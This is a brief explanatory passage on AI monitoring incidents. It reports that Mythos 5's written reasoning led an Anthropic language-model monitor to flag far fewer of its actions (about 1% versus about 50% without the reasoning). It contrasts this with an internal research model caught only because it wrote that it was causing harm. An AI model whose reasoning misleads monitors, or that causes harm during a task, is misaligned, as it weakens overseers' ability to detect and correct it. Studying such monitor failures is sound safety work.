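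Mythos 5's written reasoning could mislead other observers too. Anthropic ran one of its language-model monitors on the record of the incident. The monitor flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the reasoning, and about 50% when it could not. In the internal research model's incident, the reasoning helped the monitor, which caught the incident only because the model had written that it was causing harm.
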